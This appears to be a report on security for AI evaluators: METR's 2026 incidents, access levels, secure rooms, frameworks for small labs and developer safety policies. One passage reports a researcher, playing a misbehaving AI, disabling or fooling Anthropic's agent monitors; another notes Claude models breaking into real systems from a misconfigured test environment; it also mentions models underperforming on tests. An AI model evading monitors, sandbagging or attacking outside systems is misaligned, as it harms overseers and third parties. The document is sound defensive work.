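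METR sends logs from most platforms to a security monitoring system (SIEM). Automated tools prompt staff to confirm new logins and escalate any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. An outside auditor's report on these controls (SOC 2 Type I) gave developers some further assurance. But all these controls depend on METR's keys and data being on METR's own systems.

### March: a key on a personal server

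In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon's cloud. The researcher had deliberately put the control page on the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had written the page with little human checking, and a flaw in the code silently switched the login off, so anybody could use the page for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching records of newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its API key and got it. They also added their own login key so that they could come back. Over the next three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

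Losses averaging nearly $29,000 a day went unnoticed for three reasons. First, METR's evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and its tests of unreleased models produce so many odd error messages that staff had become used to them. Second, its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding the rate limit. Third, the credits were free, so no alarming invoice arrived, and the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. If an alert had gone off at the start and reached the right person under METR's 12-hour rule, the loss at the average rate would have been about $14,000.

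The separation between sensitive and ordinary work held. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or information, and the stolen key gave access only to models that any customer could use. METR and its security consultancy, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had accessed anything else.

METR's hardware keys, program allowlist and layered network did not apply to the server because it was outside the systems they protect. The login page failed open instead of denying access by default. The model access key was also too powerful, since it had no spending limit and worked from a machine that METR did not manage. A safer design, even for public models, would keep the developers' keys inside METR's gateway and give researchers short-lived tokens that work only through it.

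METR responded thoroughly once it recognised the theft. It revoked all of the researcher's access, preserved a copy of the server for investigation, replaced every key on it, copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the developer. METR has since clarified its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines, and researchers need a security review before they make an application public. It has also added spending alerts to keys where the developer supports them, and has worked to remove alerts that staff had learned to ignore.

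### May: a public page and a misfiled database

In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in every service METR had on the public internet. They tried passwords stolen from other sites, attempted to get login tokens, scanned new services as they appeared, and sent phishing messages to staff.

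METR found no evidence that any of these attempts succeeded. Its login rules probably helped, because an attacker can do little with a stolen password when the system accepts only FIDO2 logins.

Meanwhile, the hackers could reach a page where METR let the public read transcripts it had released. The page also exposed a way to query the database behind it. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug let them return unpublished data as well. That should still have revealed only outputs from public models, but someone had accidentally put outputs from sensitive models in the same database.

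An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the query service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had briefly tried the same service before METR knew about the campaign, but the evidence does not suggest that they found the bug. METR considers it highly unlikely that they read the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without causing an error message.

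This is reasonable evidence but not proof. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its earlier records were probably less complete than it would have liked. METR switched off the faulty service when it first heard of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It was also lucky that the hackers did not try the service again.

The sensitive outputs were exposed because the query service, the bug and the misfiled data coincided. Of the three, misfiling is the hardest to prevent by telling people to be careful. If staff misfile one transcript in 1,000, a database of 100,000 will contain about 100 that should not be there. Software can sort outputs more reliably because each one is generated with a particular key. If that key gives access to a sensitive model, the platform can label the output as sensitive when it is created, and the public database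 can reject anything with that label.

METR now runs its public pages in an environment separate from its internal systems, rather than relying on better filing alone. A mistake on a public page should therefore no longer expose internal data. During the attack, METR switched off nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data until it understood what was happening. A research organisation can do that more easily than a company with paying customers.

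METR described both incidents as near misses. After them, it shut down old systems it no longer needed, shortened the life of its credentials and began monitoring for unusual use of API keys. It published its account in August, after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes.

### Apollo Research: secret until someone decides otherwise

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has published less about its defences, and in less detail, than METR. In an early policy, Apollo declined to discuss its security practices in public. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists role-based access, protection for staff computers, physical security and logging.

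Its approach to secrecy is clearer. The early policy had three levels: public, private (for all staff and sometimes selected outsiders) and secret (for named people only). Every new project started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify doing so. The 2025 norms keep that default. Applied to data, the same default would have helped METR in May by keeping outputs that nobody had yet sorted out of a database of less sensitive material.

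Apollo's early policy also proposed hiding models' names in software. Staff would use the developers' models through an internal program that showed a researcher only a label such as "model 1". This is stronger than a codename in one respect, because the researcher does not have to know the real name and so cannot reveal it by accident. But a researcher who studies a model for weeks may well recognise it, and may need to know the developer to interpret the results.

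Outsiders can learn much more from METR's publications than from Apollo's. Because Apollo discloses little, attackers have no description of its defences, but other small organisations also have little to copy.

### What deeper access adds, and what it risks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access. The levels are meant to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary for "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions but does not define in practical terms.

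| | AL1, "black box" | AL2, "grey box" | AL3, "white box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and outputs, including hidden reasoning and versions without safety training | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Also the model's full internal calculations |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards | Also run-time settings and the developer's test methods | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
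| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Added security risk | Leaked bypass methods and dangerous answers | Clues to the model's size and architecture | Reverse engineering of the model's parameters |

The argument for deeper access is that prompts alone can miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a model may refuse or underperform for reasons its answers do not reveal. Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that safety training has hidden, and examining the model's internal calculations can uncover problems that no prompt has triggered. A shallow test that wrongly finds a model safe may also do harm, because the developer could release the model based on that result.

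But each addition also gives a thief more to steal. An attacker can use token probabilities to calculate details of the model's architecture that the developer keeps secret. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals produces a dataset that could help somebody else do the same. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards can probably control these risks and that developers could offer AL2 today. They are less certain about AL3. As far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

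Longer access also increases the security risk. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Access for twenty business days, or four weeks, gives an attacker four times as long to find and use a key. METR's stolen key was in use for three weeks, so a key that expired after one week would have cut the theft short. Developers can allow longer evaluations while limiting this risk by issuing keys that last about a day and renewing them automatically on approved machines until the evaluation ends.

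The names of the levels can also mislead. "Black box" sounds like ordinary customer access, but AL1 includes models without safety training, which are some of the most useful to a criminal. Security depends on which version of the model a key gives access to, as well as how far inside it the evaluator can look. METR's categories handle this better because they treat a key to a model without its normal safeguards as sensitive, whether or not it exposes the internals.

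### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to match kinds of access with threats. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026. The project drew on 39 experts and three workshops, and was funded by Google.

The framework has seven categories of risk:

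- model theft, including distillation;
- reconstruction of a model from knowledge of how its developer trained it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after the permission has ended.

It treats real-world harm, such as a cyberattack, as a possible outcome of the others. A matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of its ratings for access that evaluators may receive:

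| Access | Model theft | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that the attack would be much harder without it. It does not mean that the harm is likely. Hurel and colleagues rate access that lets someone change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind overall, because the changes can affect everyone who uses the model later. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

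Most of the examples in the RUSI paper do not involve evaluation work, so METR's incidents are a useful check on it. The March theft began with a credential for sending prompts (rated medium), and the May mistake exposed test results (rated high). Two cases cannot confirm the paper's ratings, but they support its view that even the shallowest access needs protection.

These incidents also expose a weakness in the paper's list of controls. It assigns every technical control, including hardware security keys and least privilege, to the developer and nothing to the evaluator alone. The decisive errors in March were a key on a researcher's personal server and a login page that failed open. In May they were a bug in METR's own software and a misfiled dataset. A developer could have limited the damage in March with a spending limit or an expiry date, but it could not have fixed METR's database.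 The paper does propose that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access, which would at least give evaluators a reason to fix such problems.

RUSI borrows the AL1 to AL3 labels from Charnock and colleagues but places hidden reasoning and system prompts at AL2, whereas the earlier paper places them at AL1. A developer and an evaluator who both agree to "AL1 access" could therefore expect different things, which the labels were meant to prevent. Until the two definitions match, a contract should list the model version, the outputs and the dates.

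### Secure rooms

Developers could also have evaluators come to their premises, or to a guarded room elsewhere, to use sensitive access. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed this for evaluators who need to work with a model's internals. The rooms would be like those that intelligence agencies use for secret documents. Visitors hand in their phones and bags, the walls block sound and radio signals, and guards check for devices left behind. Inside, the evaluator can examine the model freely.

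Volkov and colleagues proposed secure rooms in response to the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had given outsiders a copy of the weights, although Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the Mistral copy went to business partners, not auditors. The argument for secure rooms is therefore strong when evaluators have access to the weights, but much weaker when they only send prompts.

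They also suggested a cheaper version, a laptop with no working ports that only connects to the developer's research system. A person can still read the screen but cannot copy files quickly. Suppose each screen shows 2 kilobytes and someone photographs a new one every second without a break. Copying the 144-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier example would take about two years and three months, although a short training method would fit in one photograph.

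The paper suggests that secure rooms could be cost-effective if several organisations shared them, for instance at universities, but leaves the calculation for later. It was also unclear whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten. That difference decides whether the idea is practical, because an evaluator with 20 business days would get the equivalent of 16 days' work in the first case and two in the second.

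### Working inside the developer's systems

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

Such visits can allow tests that would be impossible from outside. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for weeks with access to its internal systems. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, which would not have been possible with only an API key for a model.

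The developer gains control over more of the evaluation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data.

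Evaluators also have secrets to protect. SecureBio shares some of its test tasks with nobody, so that it can tell whether a model has seen the others in training. If it ran those tasks on a developer's machines, it would have to trust the developer not to read them. In an early policy, Apollo offered to let developers run some of its tests themselves, under supervision. This leaves the evaluator with less to guard but gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

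In November 2026 OpenAI turned visits of this kind into a programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, and the programme's rules provide for a secure environment on site and "cool off periods". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet that pledge.

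An assessor with an employee's access is another insider, and may go on to work with a competitor. That risk justifies narrow permissions, logs and a second person's approval, which a developer should require of its own staff anyway. But it is a poor reason to give assessors less access than employees get, unless the developer can say what an assessor could do that an employee with the same permissions could not.

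### Technical privacy methods

The simplest technical method is a more capable API that lets the evaluator request measurements inside the model. The developer's servers run each measurement and return only the result, so the weights never leave those servers. But the developer has to build and maintain each operation, and the results may still reveal details of the architecture.

A second method uses a secure enclave based on confidential computing. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the tests, and the hardware keeps each side from reading what the other supplied. Only the results both agreed on come out. This would protect SecureBio's private tasks as well as the developer's weights. Charnock and colleagues note that such systems need all parties to be online at once, and that privacy tools in general must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for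 large models. An enclave also has the weaknesses of its hardware, including vulnerability to attacks by someone with physical access.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a third possibility. They let a developer prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model without revealing the weights or other private data. They could be useful for checking a developer's claims about its own tests, but they are still too slow for routine use on frontier models.

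None of these methods protects the outputs that the evaluator is supposed to see. If a model without safeguards writes working instructions for an attack, the evaluator has to read the instructions to judge them, and a transcript will probably include them. Evaluators must also contain a model's actions during a test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfigured third-party test environment had let Claude models without cyber safeguards reach the internet, where they broke into real systems.

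Most small evaluators can sensibly test through an API when prompts are enough, and use the developer's machines for any work that needs the model's internals. They should keep their API keys behind their own gateway, with a spending limit and an expiry date. After each evaluation, they can return the keys and delete the transcripts they no longer need, so a later intruder would find less to steal.

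## How can a small lab fit a standard security framework to its size?

A lab of 15 people cannot copy the defences of a company with a large security department, but several bodies publish lists of security measures that an organisation of any size can adapt. Most of these measures protect ordinary business data, so a lab that borrows access to a model or holds weights has to decide which to keep, what to add and, occasionally, what to drop.

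### What the five main frameworks ask for

NIST (2024) wrote the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) for organisations of every size. It describes results and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them. The results are grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF 2.0*, a software vendor's guide, counts 106 results. An organisation writes a current profile of the results it achieves now and a target profile of those it wants, then works on the difference. The framework fits a small lab because the lab sets its own target, though this also allows it to set an easy one.

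NIST's companion guide for small businesses (2024) cuts the framework down to about 40 actions and adds blank forms for an inventory and a list of emergency contacts. An edition for AI exists only as a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which NIST discussed at a workshop in January 2026.

The CIS Controls, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, are more concrete. Version 8.1, which CIS (2024) matched to NIST's six functions, contains 153 safeguards in three implementation groups (IGs). IG1 has 56 safeguards against the most common attacks, and CIS wants every organisation to start there. IG2 adds 74, and CIS says some of these depend on specialist expertise and enterprise-grade technology. IG3 adds the last 23, for organisations that CIS expects to employ security specialists.

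Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme with a single tier of requirements. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) covers firewalls, secure configuration, updates, user access and malware. Organisations must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days and use multifactor login for cloud services. Missing either requirement now means automatic failure, according to *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The scheme does not require monitoring, incident response or backups, though it recommends backups.

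ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing security. It has seven mandatory clauses about management and 93 controls, according to *ISO 27001 requirements explained* by the certification company QMS. An organisation chooses controls by assessing its own risks and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. Two labs with the same certificate may therefore have different defences.

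SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service provider, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its security category has 33 criteria. The provider writes its own controls to meet them, and the auditor judges whether they are good enough. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which was three months in Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024).

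| Framework | Requirements | Cost for 15 people | What somebody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 | 106 outcomes, from which the lab chooses | No fee | Nothing, unless the lab arranges it |
| CIS Controls | 56, 130 or 153 safeguards | No fee | Nothing, unless the lab arranges it |
| Cyber Essentials | Five groups of controls, all mandatory | £440 plus VAT | The lab's answers to a questionnaire |
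| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same | About £1,600 plus VAT | A random sample of devices |
| ISO 27001 | Seven clauses, and up to 93 controls | Probably nearer £6,000 than £30,000 | The management system and chosen controls |
| SOC 2, security | 33 criteria | The auditor's fee, and weeks to a year of preparation | Design on one date, or operation over a period |

The Cyber Essentials prices come from Forensic Control (2026), a firm that sells both certificates. The ISO range, from very small firms to large ones, comes from *How do you become cyber certified?* (2025) by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. Secureframe estimates that preparing for SOC 2 takes 6 to 12 months without automation tools and as little as a few weeks with them, but it sells such tools.

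The number of requirements in a framework is a poor guide to its difficulty. User access, one of the five Cyber Essentials groups, contains more than half a dozen separate duties, while a single CSF outcome may take an afternoon or a year. A lab of 15 will probably do best with IG1 as its working list, because it consists of specific tasks. In Britain, Cyber Essentials is a cheap way to check some of the same controls. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 can wait until a developer or funder asks for one, since a small team that prepares for an audit too early may spend months writing policies before it has secured its keys.

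### A method in six steps

CIS's *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024) bases the choice of group on an organisation's size, data, resources, threats and risk. A small AI lab's size and budget suggest IG1, but its data and likely attackers suggest IG3. The lab can resolve this conflict by choosing a level for each asset instead of one for the whole organisation. NIST explicitly allows several profiles with different scopes.

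1. *List the assets.* NIST's form has columns for each asset's use, owner, sensitive data, login method and the risk to the business if it loses access. For model access and weights, the lab should add a column for the harm if somebody else gets a copy.
2. *Name the attackers each asset would draw.* RAND's classes are enough for this. Staff email attracts ordinary fraudsters, while unpublished weights may attract a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency.
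3. *Apply the lowest tier everywhere.* That means all 56 IG1 safeguards, on every laptop and account.
4. *Add measures from higher tiers for the few sensitive assets.* For example, CIS puts software allowlisting in IG2 and logs of access to sensitive data in IG3.
5. *Put those assets in a small separate zone.* The lab then has to consider the other 97 safeguards for perhaps three people and two machines, and not for everybody.
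6. *Write down what is left undone.* Each entry in this risk register needs an owner, a reason and a date for another look.

The zone in step 5 needs its own accounts and network, because a folder that is only labelled as restricted would still depend on the same administrators and laptops. Cyber Essentials has a similar concept, a "sub-set" that a firewall or virtual network separates from the rest. The sub-set must include any cloud services that hold its data and at least some staff devices. These rules are sensible for a lab's zone too, because an intruder usually reaches a server through somebody's laptop.

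A hypothetical lab has eleven researchers, two engineers and two operations staff. One engineer spends half of each week on security. Three of the researchers work on a project that could take one of two forms. In the first, a developer gives the lab API access to an unreleased model for six weeks. In the second, the lab keeps the weights of an unpublished model, with its safeguards removed, on machines rented from a cloud company.

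| Asset | Likely attacker | If somebody copies it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff email and documents | Fraudsters with stolen passwords | The thief can impersonate staff to partners | IG1 |
| Keys to public models | Criminals who use or resell access | A large bill, until the lab cancels the key | IG1 and a spending limit |
| Key to the unreleased model (first version) | Criminal groups, rival developers | Misuse, until the developer cancels the key | Separate zone |
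| Transcripts from that model (first version) | The same | Permanent loss of secrecy | Separate zone |
| Weights without safeguards (second version) | Criminal syndicates, perhaps states | Permanent use by the thief | Separate zone, or leave them elsewhere |
| Data used to remove the safeguards (second version) | The same | Others can repeat the method | Same zone as the weights |

### Borrowing API access

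The lab that borrows access should take these measures in order, starting with the ones that prevent the likeliest thefts.

1. *Keep the developer's key in a gateway.* Researchers get short-lived tokens that work only through it. They can't leave the key on a personal server, as happened at METR, if they never have it.
2. *Require hardware keys for every login.* Two keys for each of 15 people cost £1,500 at £50 apiece, and they make stolen passwords almost useless.
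3. *Allow project work only on managed laptops and the lab's own cloud accounts.* The other measures do not apply to a machine that nobody knows about.
4. *Set a spending limit, an alert and an expiry date on the key.* If normal use costs $300 a day and the limit is $600, a thief who goes unnoticed for three weeks can take at most $12,600. METR's attacker used about $600,000 of credits in that time.
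5. *Store the transcripts separately.* The gateway should label each one with the model that produced it, and only the three researchers should be able to read them.
6. *Keep public pages in a different cloud account.* A bug in a results page then exposes only what is already public.
7. *Update automatically.* METR's SOC 2 report sets a deadline of three days for critical patches, which is much safer than 14 for a lab that attackers have reason to target.
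8. *Confine the agents under test.* They should be able to contact the gateway and nothing else, so that a capable model cannot attack outsiders from the lab's machines.
9. *Collect logs in one place and alert on a few events.* Logins from new devices, bulk reads of transcripts and requests outside working hours are enough to start with. One engineer could not investigate much more.
10. *Write a one-page response plan.* NIST's guide asks for somebody in charge, a list of people to call and the lab's reporting duties. The lab should add the developer's emergency number and practise cancelling the key.

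The first five must be ready before the lab receives the key. The lab should refuse access if they aren't, or if nobody will be available to respond to an alert during the six weeks. It should also refuse a key that the developer cannot cancel quickly, or a model without safeguards if it could answer the research question using the public version. If the lab needs the model without safeguards but cannot protect the transcripts, it can ask to work on the developer's premises.

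### Holding weights on rented machines

The second lab's model is more dangerous but in one respect easier to protect, because the lab has no customers and hardly any data needs to leave its machines. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and takes up 200 gigabytes, and the researchers need 100 megabytes of results a day. If the lab limits outgoing data to that amount, a full copy would take 2,000 days to leave. If the model were compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues achieved with a much smaller model, the copy would be about 29 gigabytes and would still take more than nine months.

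1. *Keep one encrypted copy, in a cloud account used for nothing else.* An intruder in the lab's email then has no direct route to the weights, and the staff know where every copy is.
2. *Send all outgoing data through a relay with a daily limit.* The relay must belong to another account with its own administrator, so that an intruder on the machines that run the model cannot raise the limit.
3. *Run the machines only while somebody is at work.* If they run for 50 hours a week, the weights spend about 70 percent of the week encrypted, with no machine able to decrypt them. The key server has to enforce the hours. The lab also pays less rent.
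4. *Use two dedicated laptops and hardware keys for administration.* Nobody reads email or browses the web on these laptops, which removes the usual ways to infect them.
5. *Require a second person for any change to permissions, network rules or the decryption key.* In a team of three, that person is probably a friend who wants the experiment to go ahead, so the approver should come from outside the project.
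6. *Let jobs read the weights, but not people.* Nobody can then copy the file with an ordinary command.
7. *Turn off automatic backups for this account.* NIST's guide and most others recommend regular backups, but a backup of the weights is another copy to steal. If a disk fails, the lab can ask the model's owner for the file again.
8. *Install only software that somebody has checked, from a local store.* A malicious package would otherwise run right beside the weights.
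9. *Shut the zone automatically when an alarm goes off.* It takes more than four full-time people to watch a system for all 168 hours of the week, and this lab has half of one. A false alarm costs a few hours of research.
10. *Choose machines with confidential computing, and delete everything at the end.* The hardware makes it harder for the cloud company's administrators to read the memory. Deletion has to include disks, snapshots and test copies.

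The first six and the two shutdown rules must work before the weights arrive. An outside tester should try to extract a harmless file the same size as the weights.

Even with all ten measures, the lab cannot credibly claim to meet RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It has too few people to investigate a break-in or keep its administrators independent of one another. It should therefore leave the weights with the developer if a thief could use the model to cause mass casualties, or if a capable state would want it. The researchers can send their experiments to the developer's machines or work at the developer's site. This may be slow and gives the developer some control over the research, but a leak would be far worse because it is permanent.

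The decision is different if the lab started from a model that anyone can download, because a thief could remove that model's safeguards without stealing the lab's copy, perhaps for less than it would cost to break in. Holding a copy without safeguards is reasonable if the method for removing them is already public and cheap. If the lab has found a much better method, it has to protect that method and the training data as carefully as the weights.

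For both versions of the lab, the risk register might begin like this:

| Left undone | Reason for accepting it | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access: nobody watches alerts at night | The spending limit caps the loss, and the developer can cancel the key | The developer offers a model without safeguards |
| Borrowed access: a researcher could photograph transcripts | The three researchers need to read them | The transcripts contain working instructions for an attack |
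| Weights: someone at the data centre could tamper with a server | The lab cannot guard a rented building | The project needs a more capable model |
| Weights: a state agency could probably get in | No affordable measure would stop it | Before accepting any weights that a state would want |

The lab should give this register to the developer that lends the access. The developer can then add its own protections, such as a lower spending limit at night, or decide not to lend the access.

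### What METR's SOC 2 report proves

A developer usually sees a certificate rather than a risk register. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* is a useful example because METR had about 30 staff and borrows the kind of access described above. The audit firm Insight Assurance signed the report on 16 December 2025. In its opinion, METR had suitably designed its security controls as of 1 August 2025 and had described them fairly.

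The Type I opinion holds only "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", which the examination does not test. For example, the auditor can say that a rule removing former employees' access within three days is sensible, but not whether anybody followed it. A Type II report would give some evidence of whether they did. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the company, which studies the inner workings of AI models, passed a Type II audit with no exceptions. The company also obtained a SOC 3 report, a summary for the public.

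The auditor examined one system, METR's production platform for running evaluations. It includes the program that passes requests to models, the servers that run tests, the stores of results, a web viewer, and the management of secrets and alerts. The audit excluded "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts" and Amazon's data centres, whose physical security the auditor took as given. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report each year to cover that gap.

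METR wrote the controls itself, so a reader has to check their wording as well as the auditor's opinion. One requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys", which could describe a fairly weak login. In practice, METR (2026) permits only FIDO2 at its central login. Two organisations could therefore satisfy the same SOC 2 criterion with very different protection against phishing. Other controls, such as annual performance reviews and an organisation chart, have little to do with whether a thief can get a model key.

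The machine that an attacker breached in March 2026 was almost certainly outside the audit's boundary, although METR doesn't say so outright in either document. METR calls it a researcher's personal server, and after the breach it tightened its rules on putting credentials on "non-METR infrastructure". Even if the server had been in one of METR's accounts, an experimental machine for running agents would probably have counted as a developer sandbox. The stolen key's status is less clear. It belonged to METR's account, and the audit covered how METR managed secrets, but only as support for the production platform. Those controls didn't cover the copy on the researcher's server.

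The March breach happened seven months after the date the auditor examined, so the report would have been weak evidence about security that month even for a machine inside the audit boundary. A Type II report on the same platform would not have helped, because it would have tested the production systems for longer but still left out the researcher's server. The mistake in May was closer to the audited system, which included stores of evaluation results and a web viewer. METR does not say whether this was the public viewer that had the bug.

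Another framework, Cyber Essentials, might have covered the researcher's server and still missed the flaw. It includes employees' own devices, physical or virtual, if they use the organisation's data or services, so the server would probably have been in scope. It also requires users to log in before they can reach those services, but it excludes custom-written parts of web applications, such as the researcher's faulty login page. The lab would also have had to know the server existed before it could list it for an assessor.

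Cyber Essentials has had a similar problem with known devices. IASME found that a few organisations that failed the Plus test then updated only the machines in the auditor's sample, leaving the rest vulnerable. Since April 2026, auditors have retested the original sample and a new random one, and a second failure costs the organisation its basic certificate as well. Organisations must also justify anything they leave out of scope, but the public certificate describes only what is included. A developer about to lend a key should therefore ask the lab for the list of exclusions and ask where its staff may put the key.

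## How can outsiders tell whether the defences work?

A developer can refuse to lend a model to a lab that won't answer questions about its security, but outsiders rarely have such leverage over the developer. They can read its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and how it will protect a model that has them. They can also ask who has tested the protection and what the law requires the company to disclose.

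### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 standard, which its roadmap says aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It recommends that all developers adopt something close to RAND's SL4 once a model can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to that alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

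Anthropic makes one firmer commitment, which is to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale but adds a level, 2+, which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but thinks automated defence could limit the harm and higher security would hold back innovation too much. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, so its "level 3" may not match RAND's list for SL3.

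Google can also proceed with security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, weak security at one company could justify weak security at the others.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, but does not say which attackers the company's security should stop. This began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded with measures including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of weights. Outsiders had no published standard for Critical models to compare these measures with.

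OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the law in California and the EU.

| Developer | Trigger | Promised or recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 |
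| Anthropic | A substitute for the few experts who could design new ones | At least ASL-3; about SL4 as advice to the industry |
| Anthropic | Automation of AI research | Security research projects and close internal monitoring; about SL4 as advice to the industry |
| Google | Severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google | AI progress well above its historical rate | SL3 |
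| Google | Automation of any of its AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | High capability | Safeguards before release, with independent security audits |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | Safeguards during development as well |

### A scorecard for the promises

In a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks. It rated each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 and Google DeepMind 20, and the median was 18.

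Security scores varied the most of any in the study's section on safeguards. Amazon scored 74 percent for describing its security measures, helped by nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent, Meta scored 10, and xAI and Naver scored 0. Google DeepMind scored 75 percent for stating how much security is enough, while OpenAI scored 10.

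Hardly any company offered evidence that its measures were sufficient. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50 percent, because it uses mathematical proof to check some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent for testing theirs. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial check by outsiders, and each scored 25 percent for that.

SaferAI acknowledges that it scored documents. A well-defended company will therefore score badly if it publishes little, and firm promises will earn a company a good score even if it breaks them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which scored highest (90 percent) for stating how much security is enough.

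The scores therefore indicate fairly well what outsiders could hold a company to, but they are a poor guide to how hard its weights are to steal. Some are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Google raised its security level for misuse from SL2 to SL2+ in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the research centre GovAI, welcomes Google's change but notes that the framework still doesn't say when outside experts will take part or what they will see.

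### Who counts as an insider?

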